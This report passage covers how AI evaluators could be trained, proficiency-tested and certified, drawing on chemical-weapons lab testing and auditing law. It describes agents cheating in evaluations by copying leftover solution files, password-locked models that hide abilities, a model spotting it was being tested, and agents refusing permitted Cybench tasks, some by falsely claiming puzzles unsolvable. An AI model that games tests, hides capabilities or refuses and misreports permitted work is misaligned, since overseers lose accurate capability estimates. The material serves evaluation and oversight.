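The International Programme on AI Evaluation is one of the few academic courses devoted to this work. Its organisers offered 40 places on a 150-hour pilot course in 2026, taught online from February to April and then in Valencia for a week in May. The course covers measurement, statistics, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and governance, with workshops on cyber, chemical and biological tests. Participants finish by designing and running their own evaluation in small teams. They receive a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a year's full-time study. Open Philanthropy, a US funder, supported the course, and participants paid only for visas and insurance. The organisers planned to turn the course into a master's degree.

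Commercial training is shorter. The auditing company BABL AI offered 30 places on a five-week course for $3,000 from March 2026, according to its own announcement, *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp* (Werner, 2026). Applicants needed some Python, statistics and experience of AI assurance. The course teaches the company's in-house methods, including risk assessment and red-teaming. Participants get a certificate of completion and early access to an exam for a full certification, which the company expected to launch later that year.

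Between them, these two courses offered 70 places in 2026. The UK institute alone has more technical staff than that.

Much of the other training is informal. Anyone can learn Inspect for free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. An evaluator who knows Inspect can therefore read their logs without learning a new system. The UK institute has also released an Engineering Playbook, and non-profits in several countries have adopted its tools. Sharing a tool makes it easier to train people, but newcomers who only copy existing tests will also copy the mistakes in them.

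Secondments could teach what a manual can't, such as how an experienced engineer decides that a harness is limiting a model's performance. B could send an engineer to A for six months, if A's developers and security officials agreed. Little is public about whether institutes do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar approach for auditors, who would learn on the job in teams drawn from several organisations and also take formal courses. The joint testing exercises already offer a little of this, since institutes compare logs and write up the results together. But an institute learns mainly from the tasks it performs, and in those exercises some members ran models while others translated and annotated.

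None of this training certifies that someone can evaluate a dangerous capability. The Valencia diploma and BABL AI's certificate show that a person completed a course, and a credit in a joint report shows that they contributed. A ministry could hire someone with all three and still not know how much cheating they would miss in a set of transcripts. Kalkar and colleagues state that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

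### Reading transcripts

Transcript review is hard to do well because there is so much to read, though a beginner can start on it within days. The 2025 agentic exercise produced thousands of transcripts, some of them hundreds of steps long.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest guidance so far. Researchers from the UK institute, the US centre, METR, RAND and several other organisations wrote it. In its method, reviewers first decide what they want to know, organise the logs and read some of them by hand. They then narrow the question to something they can observe, build a scanner (software that searches every transcript for it), check the scanner against human judgment and use the results.

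The paper follows one example through all seven steps. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles from the joint exercises. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The low score was therefore partly due to unwillingness rather than a lack of skill.

To find out how common this was, the researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". That missed many refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The model chose the same category as a human in 99% of 400 transcripts. After noticing in the results that some agents gave up by claiming that the puzzle had no solution,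 the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal.

The example also contains a shortcut that trainees shouldn't copy. One of the researchers labelled the 400 transcripts, and the team then checked the revised scanner against the same set. This can't have mattered much, because accuracy was already at 99%. For a harder question, reviewers should check the final scanner on fresh transcripts, for the same reason that evaluators hold back tasks for the final run.

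Reviewers can't read everything, so they need to know where to look. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with these runs:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut
- runs that ended close to a limit on tokens or messages
- tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different results
- agents that solved hard tasks and failed easier ones

These are good places to find problems, but reviewers also need a random sample to estimate how common a problem is.

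They also need to read transcripts that the scanner did not flag, which beginners are likely to skip. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for cheating, and a reviewer confirms 45 of them, so 90% of the flags are correct. The reviewer then reads 100 of the other 950 transcripts and finds four more cases. That suggests the scanner missed about 38 cases in total, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 93. If it missed 38, it found only 54% of the cheating.

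Reviewers should work without knowing what the scanner decided or what result their colleagues hope for. When a question requires judgment, several people should label the same transcripts, and their disagreements will often reveal a vague definition. Reviewers need complete logs for this work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) stresses the model's written reasoning, which often shows an intention to cheat before the model acts on it.

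Experienced teams miss things too. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later. Dubois and colleagues admit that much of their advice comes from informal experiments, and that nobody yet knows how many transcripts are needed to check a scanner. This skill therefore has no proven curriculum, which is a good reason to test reviewers directly.

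### A proficiency test in numbers

Suppose an institute gives a trainee 100 transcripts of successful runs. Experts have established that the agent cheated in 20 of them, for example by copying a leftover solution file. The trainee doesn't know how many runs involved cheating.

| | Trainee flags it | Trainee passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cheated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| The agent did not cheat | 4 | 76 | 80 |
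| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The trainee agrees with the experts on 12 + 76 = 88 transcripts, or 88%, but a trainee who flagged nothing would score 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The trainee flags 16% of transcripts and the experts flag 20%. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, they would agree in this proportion of cases:

Chance agreement = 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70

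Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the trainee achieved:

κ = (0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would call 0.6 moderate and accept it, even though the trainee missed 8 of the 20 cases of cheating, or 40%. Another trainee could find all 20 cases but wrongly flag 12 honest runs. That trainee would also agree with the experts on 88% of transcripts, with a kappa of about 0.7, but every error would be a false flag. A proficiency test should therefore separately report the share of cheating missed and the share of honest runs wrongly flagged.

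The final score can also mask the trainee's errors. Suppose the 100 successes came from 250 runs, a raw score of 40%. Excluding the successes achieved by cheating, the true score is 80 out of 250, or 32%. The trainee discounts 16 successes and reports 84 out of 250, or about 34%. This is nearly right, but only because the four false alarms offset half of the eight misses. If the agent had cheated in 50 of the 100 successes, a trainee with the same error rates would report about 27% when the true score was 20%.

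One test of this size can't measure a reviewer precisely. The 95% interval for the share of cheating missed runs from about 22% to 61%. An institute can use more cheating transcripts or repeat the test. Suppose the pass mark is 16 of the 20 cases, with a separate limit on false alarms:

| Share of cheating the reviewer finds in the long run | Chance of passing once | Chance of passing three times in a row |
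|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 75% | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 96% | 88% |

A reviewer who misses a quarter of the cheating would often pass a single test but would rarely pass three. Most good reviewers would still pass all three.

### How the chemical weapons inspectorate tests laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, relies on repeated tests of this kind. A sample its inspectors collect could show that a state has broken the treaty, and governments on opposing sides have to believe the analysis. The OPCW therefore sends real samples only to laboratories it has designated.

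The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally runs two proficiency tests a year for laboratories that analyse environmental samples. One laboratory prepares samples containing certain chemicals, the participants try to identify them, and a different laboratory helps evaluate the answers. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the testing also covers how participants process samples, document who has handled them, and report what they found.

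The grading penalizes false positives more heavily than missed chemicals. In results published by OPCW (2022), an Algerian police laboratory missed four chemicals and got a D. A Brazilian navy laboratory reported six chemicals correctly, though with too little data for two of them, and got an F because it also reported one that wasn't there. A false positive in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a state. A participant that has to explain an error can't enter the next test until it has reported how it fixed the problem.

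Professional laboratories often do badly on competence tests. In one test described by OPCW (2024), four regular participants identified every chemical and gave enough supporting data, while five found fewer than half.

OPCW designates a laboratory only if it has accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and good grades in its last three tests. Three As, or two As and a B, are enough. The laboratory must normally take part in a test at least once a year to keep its designation. If it does badly, OPCW can suspend it or withdraw the designation, and sends it no real samples while it is suspended. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. The annexed grades show that exactly four laboratories, in India,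 Japan, Poland and Romania, fall short of the grade requirement.

The OPCW publishes these grades alongside each laboratory's name. Chinese, Iranian, Russian and American laboratories appear on the same list and face the same rule, which suggests that rivals can accept a common test of competence even when they trust each other very little.

The OPCW also offers training, such as the two-week online course for chemists described in its *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026). But a laboratory qualifies for designation by earning three good grades, whether or not its staff took a course.

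### What carries over to AI

The Network could copy much of this. One member could prepare a set of transcripts, another could mark the answers, and the roles could rotate. OPCW's laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests (OPCW, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take tests run to the same standard. They would also include unannounced test cases in evaluators' everyday work, because people are more careful when they know they are being graded.

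Transcript review is the easiest skill to test this way, but the other roles could have tests with known answers too:

- Engineers could search a test environment for planted faults. To check their elicitation, organisers could train a model to hide an ability unless a prompt contains a password, and see how much of it the engineers bring out without the password.
- Statisticians could analyse simulated results in which the organisers had built in a laboratory effect of known size.
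- Report writers could give their summary to officials, who would then answer questions about what the result means.
- Auditors could receive a finished evaluation that contains several errors.

Competence tests for AI evaluators shouldn't copy the OPCW's strictness about false positives unchanged. Reviewers who miss cheating will overestimate a model's capabilities, while reviewers who miss refusals will underestimate them, and a government might then allow the release of a model that it should have restricted. Missing refusals is the worse error in most dangerous-capability tests, so the pass mark for detecting refusals should be stricter.

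OPCW's yearly minimum for testing seems a better model than the privacy qualification Kalkar and colleagues mention, which professionals renew every two years. Agents change quickly, and a reviewer who was good with short transcripts may struggle with much longer ones. The certificate should also state what it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic level in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

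The OPCW tests laboratories, while these proposals mostly concern individuals. AI institutes probably need both kinds of test, because a good reviewer can't help much if the engineer deletes half the logs, and a team's strong result can depend on one person who later leaves.

Correct answers are harder to establish in AI testing than in chemical testing. A chemical is either in the sample or not, but whether using a misplaced password counts as cheating depends on the protocol. The organisers have to agree on the answer for each case beforehand and leave out cases on which experts still disagree. They could get clear examples by telling a model to cheat, but those may be too easy to detect. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners are better at finding explicit signs of cheating than subtle ones, and the same may be true of people. A fair test would mix planted cases with ones that arose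 naturally.

Once participants have discussed a set of transcripts, it also can't be reused as a secret test. The OPCW's 58th proficiency test ran from October 2025 to March 2026, whereas an AI evaluator often has about a week with a model. A proficiency test for AI evaluators should have a deadline similar to those in their real work.

Even a perfect grade would show only that a reviewer had used the method properly. Kalkar and colleagues point out that proper use doesn't prove that the method supports the conclusion. For example, a reviewer who finds every case of cheating in the office-network test still can't say whether the model would get past a hospital's security staff.

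### Skills without the means to test

Even if B sends ten people to Valencia and they all do well in the proficiency tests, it still needs access to a model, computing power, a secure place to run the evaluation, money for several years and permission to publish. The computing alone can be expensive for a small institute. Forty tasks with ten attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt could use a billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $5,000, not counting repeat tests or trials of better prompts.

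Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examine who controls these resources. Their PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into authority over a test's design and authority over the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs. They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to the Network's three joint testing exercises.

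In each of those exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other members, Australia ran models in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran them in the agentic one. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises.

Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual exercise, its staff annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agentic exercise, they built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other member outside the lead group contributed new tasks. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The LLM judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's staff, who were best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the judge that made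 them.

Canada's position was similar. Its staff did the translation, annotation and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and contributed to the cyber analysis. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't be the whole explanation.

The African projects show a related pattern. Teams that controlled the design of a test but not the resources had at most partial independence. Only two teams, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, controlled both and reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Hardware isn't always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Spanish team ran on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals could probably have obtained the same card,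 but they had no part in the design or the analysis.

The findings on Kenya and Canada are tentative because Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, which may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than other members' and may omit some runs. The documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. They may have agreed to specialise in languages because they could contribute most there. Three researchers coded each case and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they initially agreed, so the study has no equivalent of the trainee's kappa.

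They turn the framework into conditions for future exercises and apply each one to Kenya's part in the agentic exercise:

| Condition for each participant | Kenya in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including how to score it | Partly met: wrote tasks, but did not set the scoring |
| Gets computing and model access directly | Not met, as far as the record shows |
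| Has written terms of access that last several years | Not shown in public documents |
| Has tasks that reflect its own risks, and LLM judges checked in its own languages | Partly met: local risks included, but an unreliable judge |
| May publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: credited as co-authors, with no documented right to reuse |

Most of these would require little from the lead institutes. One paragraph in the agreement would be enough to grant the right to reuse data and publish separately. Every institute has to score the same way, but Kenya could write the scoring rules for the fraud tasks for all of them to use.

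Direct access is the most difficult condition to meet for unreleased models, because of the risk of leaks. It is much easier for open-weight models, which the exercises mostly used. Kenya could rerun the 156 Kiswahili tasks from the agentic exercise on the open-weight model, and Canada could do the same in Farsi. Their staff would get practice running agents, and the Network would get its first comparison of two institutes' scores in those languages.

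## Qualifying auditors and accepting results from other countries

Skilled evaluators can still work for an organisation that isn't free to report what they find. Suppose a developer claims that its model rarely breaks into office networks, and hires an audit firm to check. The firm's reviewers have passed every proficiency test, but the developer pays most of the firm's bills, chooses which logs the reviewers see and can veto their report. Country B would have little reason to rely on that audit. B therefore needs to know whether the firm is independent, as well as whether its staff are skilled. If the firm is abroad, B needs someone it trusts to have checked both.

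### Who pays, what auditors see and what they may publish

Developers usually invite outside evaluators or pay them, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer sets the terms either way. The money matters more in AI auditing than in ordinary accounting because AI auditors have few clients. If each client pays the same amount, an AI auditor with three clients would lose a third of its income by offending one and losing its business, while an accounting firm with 200 would lose 0.5%.

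*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. It also recommends a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A common fund would stop one developer from rewarding or punishing its auditor, but an auditor that was hard on all of them might still worry about its next grant. A fund run by someone other than the developers' association would be safer.

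Auditors also need information that the developer would rather keep private. Auditors who see only what a developer chooses to show are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", according to a description quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. They also describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used an algorithm from an outside supplier, FAST Enterprises. The agency depended on the supplier for data and couldn't give the state's auditor general complete or timely answers. An auditor working for B's hospitals could have the same problem, since the hospitals don't hold the developer's test records.

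To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to write down, before testing starts, what evidence they need. An oversight body would check that the request is proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the developer still withheld something, the auditor would report what it couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a proper result, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding evidence.

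Publishing evaluators' findings is already causing conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This could give evaluators far better access than a week with a model, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication soon followed. They propose several versions of each report. The developer and the oversight body would get everything, and the public would get a statement of the conditions, the overall result and its limits. The developer could dispute a finding, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

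This scheme doesn't provide for foreign governments, so B would get only the public statement and perhaps some anonymous totals, from which its hospitals would learn little. An international regime would need another version, detailed enough for institutes in other countries to judge the test.

### The AEF-1 conditions

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Adan and colleagues summarise these conditions. The right-hand column below lists evidence B could ask for to show that A's office-network test met each one.

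| Condition | Evidence B could ask for |
|---|---|
| Technical access: at least open-ended queries, ideally access to the model's internals | The access agreement and the list of model versions A used |
| Enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests | Usage records, including tuning and repeat runs |
| Enough time for a thorough assessment | The dates on which access began and ended |
| Freedom to choose the scope and methods, and to decide how to present the results | The contract, and any changes the developer asked for |
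| Openness about methods | The protocol, settings and a description of the limits |

These conditions apply to a particular evaluation, so an institute could meet them for one model but not the next. Meeting them is also little evidence of competence, because a weak team with a generous contract could satisfy all five and still miss the password in the readable folder.

Adan and colleagues criticise standards like AEF-1 because the organisations that drafted them mostly already had the resources to meet them. If B accepted only results that met AEF-1, it might exclude institutes like Kenya's, which has no documented model runs of its own. But too little computing power makes a test less accurate, even when the evaluator can't afford more. It would be better to keep the conditions and give more institutes the means to meet them.

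### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 sets a minimum, but B may also want to know how much an audit has established beyond that. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. The last column applies each level to the office-network test.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
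| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI | A tests the model, but accepts the developer's word that hospitals will get the same version |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer company statements, and a look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | A also reads the release records, interviews staff and asks how the company uses the model internally |
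| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | A checks the release records against the company's own computer systems |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would materially change the conclusion | Not yet feasible | A can show that nobody swapped the model or altered the logs |

The evidence can include the model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. An auditor needs more of this evidence to reach a higher level.

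An AAL describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous. Audit findings also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. If B relied on A's audit, it would need to learn of a lapse as soon as A did.

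Someone also has to check that different firms mean the same thing by AAL-2. The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) similarly proposes an EU taskforce that would approve outside evaluators, review them periodically, and audit evaluations by developers, the AI Office and third parties. Including the AI Office is a good idea because foreign governments have as much reason to question official tests as private ones.

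### The developers' own account

Developers describe outside testing differently. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out three purposes. Confirmation involves repeating the developer's tests, reviewing their design or checking the reasoning that leads from the results to a safety claim. Robustness work involves testing the same claim with the assessor's own methods. Supplementation involves lending the developer expertise or staff for its own tests.

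B should treat these differently. If a security firm helped the developer build the office-network test, that is supplementation, and the result isn't independent evidence even if the firm's name is on the report. Robustness work adds the most, because an error in the developer's test is unlikely to recur in a test that someone else designed. Confirmation takes fewer resources and is often useful. The Forum suggests repeating the tests whose results matter most, such as a score just below a threshold, and says that repeat tests often reveal mistakes in the original.

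The Forum's report doesn't cover auditing or checks on legal compliance. It also leaves more decisions to developers, who choose when to involve an assessor and how deeply. It says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for deep access. This is partly because the two have different purposes, and repeating a single test requires less access than auditing a whole company. But limiting assessors to "necessary" information means little unless someone other than the developer can decide what is necessary.

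The developers and their critics mostly agree about comparability. The Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare, and that accreditation is at an early stage.

### What the laws ask of auditors

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US law requiring large AI developers to have an annual independent audit, SB 315. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but had not required such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to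 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the threshold.

The law requires an audit of the developer's compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor doesn't necessarily test a model. A framework must address risk assessment, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, among other things (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework tolerated a model that breaks into half of all office networks.

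The law sets few requirements for auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but no public body decides who qualifies. Since the developer must hire the auditor, financial independence presumably means no stake in the company beyond the fee. An auditor that gets 90% of its income from one developer might still claim to meet that requirement.

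California did the reverse, with detailed rules for auditors and no duty to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which the governor approved on 9 September. It creates a status called independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the application process. (Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for organisations to obtain the status, but the text sets the deadline for the agency.) The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

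- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the methods and measures behind its assessment
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free of that company's control

An IVO may accept fees at market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. The law also requires the agency to create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and to consider false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. It can redact sensitive material from the report, but must keep the full version for five years.

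A companion law sets up a registry. Auditors will have to register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the enacted law's title uses "registration" where the 2025 bill's title used "enrollment". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 bill, *AB 1405* (2025), that version also set minimum standards for audits that state laws require. B can use a registry to confirm that a firm exists and claims to audit AI, but would need something like SB 813's criteria to judge whether the firm is any good.

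The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an outside capability test. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they have to treat the missing test as extra uncertainty. This exception could apply often because there are so few evaluators.

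| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outsider | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, every year | Nobody | Developers that sign, with two exceptions |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | The risks of an AI system or model | The model's serious risks, by testing it |
| Competence | "Competent" | Ability to assess risks and explain methods, and expert staff | Expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluation, and information security |
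| Independence | Financially independent of frontier companies | No operational or management dependence, and no fee tied to the result | No financial, operational or management dependence |
| Who decides who qualifies | No named body | A state agency | The developer, in the first instance |

The Code specifies the most relevant skills, while California has the best arrangement for checking them. Neither includes a graded test of competence like the one the chemical weapons inspectorate uses. An evaluator could meet all three sets of rules without having shown that it can find cheating in a transcript.

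None of the three fully specifies when to accept an audit from another country, though SB 813 offers a partial answer. It directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a firm prepared for "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere, provided the audits also meet California's requirements. A and B could use the same principle, but they would first have to agree on which requirements count as similar.

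US rules may change again before 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by bodies that the Department of Commerce licenses. An earlier federal draft would have overridden some state AI laws. Ohio has considered a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an auditor's methods became obsolete, and this revocation rule would be sensible in any country.

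Many of the countries that would rely on foreign audits have few rules about auditors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions, of which 90 let organisations assess themselves and 30 allow for an independent third party. Some provisions offer both. The independent checks come mostly from banking supervision and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank wants licensed financial institutions to get a yearly outside review of their AI suppliers' cybersecurity. A reviewer qualified for that may not know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

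### How other fields make results portable

Laboratories, software companies and chemical manufacturers have had to satisfy regulators in several countries without repeating every test. The three main systems they use for this each recognise something different.

The broadest is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories that the chemical weapons inspectorate also requires. A national accreditation body inspects a laboratory to confirm that it can competently do particular tests, such as measuring lead in water. Accreditation bodies from different countries then evaluate each other. Those that pass join an international arrangement, begun in 2000, under which they treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. B could therefore accept a lead measurement from A's laboratory without visiting it. The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies, not their governments,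 so a regulator in B can still ask for another test.

The laboratory can develop its own method instead of using a published one, but it must show that the method is fit for its purpose and work out how uncertain the results are. This flexibility makes the system more suitable for AI than it might seem. A's institute could probably show that its scoring software reads answers correctly and that its copied networks work. It couldn't easily show that its elicitation brings out most of a model's ability, because nobody knows the true maximum.

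The Common Criteria arrangement covers security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what the product should protect against, a licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Other members recognise the certificate. The certificate applies to one version of the product in a stated configuration, and means only that the product met the stated requirements.

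Until 2014, members of this arrangement recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven general evaluation levels. They now recognise certificates above the second level only if the laboratory tested the product against a detailed profile that members developed together for that type of product. Members made this change because they wanted results that other laboratories could compare and reproduce, which the general levels had not guaranteed. AALs are also general levels, so they may have the same problem. Members can also decline to recognise a certificate for products that will protect classified information. Governments may well want a similar exception for models that can attack their networks.

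Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept chemical safety data from laboratories in other member countries if the tests followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and the countries check each other's inspection programmes. Countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have joined the system on the same terms.

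Governments accept the data under this system but still make their own decisions. One country can ban a pesticide and another can approve it based on the same study. That would suit A and B, since they may disagree about how much risk to accept even when they agree on the score.

| System | What other countries recognise | What it needs | Does AI testing have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A laboratory's competence to do a named test | A method the laboratory has shown to be fit for purpose, and a known margin of error | Partly: for scoring and record keeping, much less for elicitation |
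| Common Criteria | A certificate for one version of a product | Detailed requirements for each type of product | No: there are no agreed requirements for a safe model |
| OECD chemical data | The data from a study, but not the decision | Shared test guidelines, and inspection of laboratories | Partly: there is guidance on simple automated tests, but no inspectorate |

The OECD guidelines usually go through trials in several laboratories before governments adopt them. AI has had only a few such trials, which found gaps of up to 23 points between two institutes' results. Standards bodies have been reluctant to settle on methods that are changing so fast. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation* says the proposed standard would not prescribe particular methods for this reason. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*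 (2026) describes a newer draft that helps organisations build their own tests. This helps a company choose a product, but it will produce more kinds of test, and B can't compare results from tests that have little in common.

Recognition also gives developers a new way to cheat. Suppose five accredited laboratories can test a model, and B acts on any score of 25% or more. The model would score 30% on average, but the laboratories' scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. One laboratory chosen at random would report less than 25% about 20% of the time. If the developer hired all five and sent B only the lowest score, B would see a figure below 25% about 68% of the time. (Both calculations assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.)

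Good laboratory practice partly solves this problem by requiring each chemical laboratory to keep a master list of its studies. Inspectors can check the list, so a laboratory can't easily hide a study that went badly. AI laboratories would need a shared list, because a developer could otherwise hide bad results by spreading its tests across several countries. The laboratories would register each test before it began, and B would refuse any result that wasn't on the list.

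### Is AI evaluation too immature for certification?

The UK AI Security Institute gave the main objection to all this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before taking its current name in February 2025. It judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It said it had a long way to go before it could claim that its tests brought out the full ability a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. It had also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others.

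Evaluation has improved since then, but the objection still applies. The Network's members haven't finished their guidance on agents, and even an accredited laboratory can't certify that a model is safe if nobody has agreed on what a safe model must do.

Certification could reasonably start with the evaluators. A laboratory can be competent to measure lead in water before anyone has agreed on how much lead is safe. Similarly, an accreditation body could confirm, without judging the model, that country A's institute keeps complete logs, checks its scoring, reports its margin of error and has no financial ties to the developer.

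California's legislators followed a similar path. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early draft in which private bodies would have certified the models themselves. If a certified model harmed someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted law certifies only auditors. It states that California doesn't endorse any model, and that an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

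The reply works for some parts of an evaluation but not for others. Suppose A's institute gets its accreditation and reports a score of 30% for the office-network test, based on 40 networks with ten attempts at each. The margin for new networks is about 11 points. To be honest about how much laboratories differ, A should also include a laboratory effect, say with a standard deviation of 6 points. The combined margin is then about 16 points:

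1.96 × √(5.6² + 6²) ≈ 16

The accredited result would be 30%, give or take 16 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 46%. B would have a more honestly reported result, but if its threshold is 25%, it still wouldn't know whether the model is above or below it. Accreditation would have helped B trust A's report without making the test much more informative.

B can also check a report that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than a report that it lacks one. If A reports that the model broke into 12 networks, B's experts can confirm this from the logs. They don't need to know whether A found the best possible prompt, since a better one could only have shown the model to be more dangerous. If A reports that the model broke into none, B has to trust that A tried hard enough, and an accreditation body has no reliable way to check that. Testing A's engineers on a model with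 a planted ability would help, but they might find that ability and still miss one that nobody knows about.

B could therefore demand safeguards based on A's accredited finding that a model is dangerous, but treat a low score as only one piece of evidence. Developers will object, fairly, that a foreign test could then count against them but never clear them, which gives them less reason to cooperate. B could offer them something in return, such as not repeating the parts of the test that A had already done properly.

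People may also misunderstand the accreditation. A hospital manager who sees that an accredited laboratory tested a model may assume that the model passed. Auditors should state on the first page of each report what the accreditation covers. Kalkar and colleagues would restrict every finding to the version, setting and users that the auditor examined, and they say that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another jurisdiction. B's hospitals would still need someone to check whether the test fits their own networks, but that is much less work than starting again.

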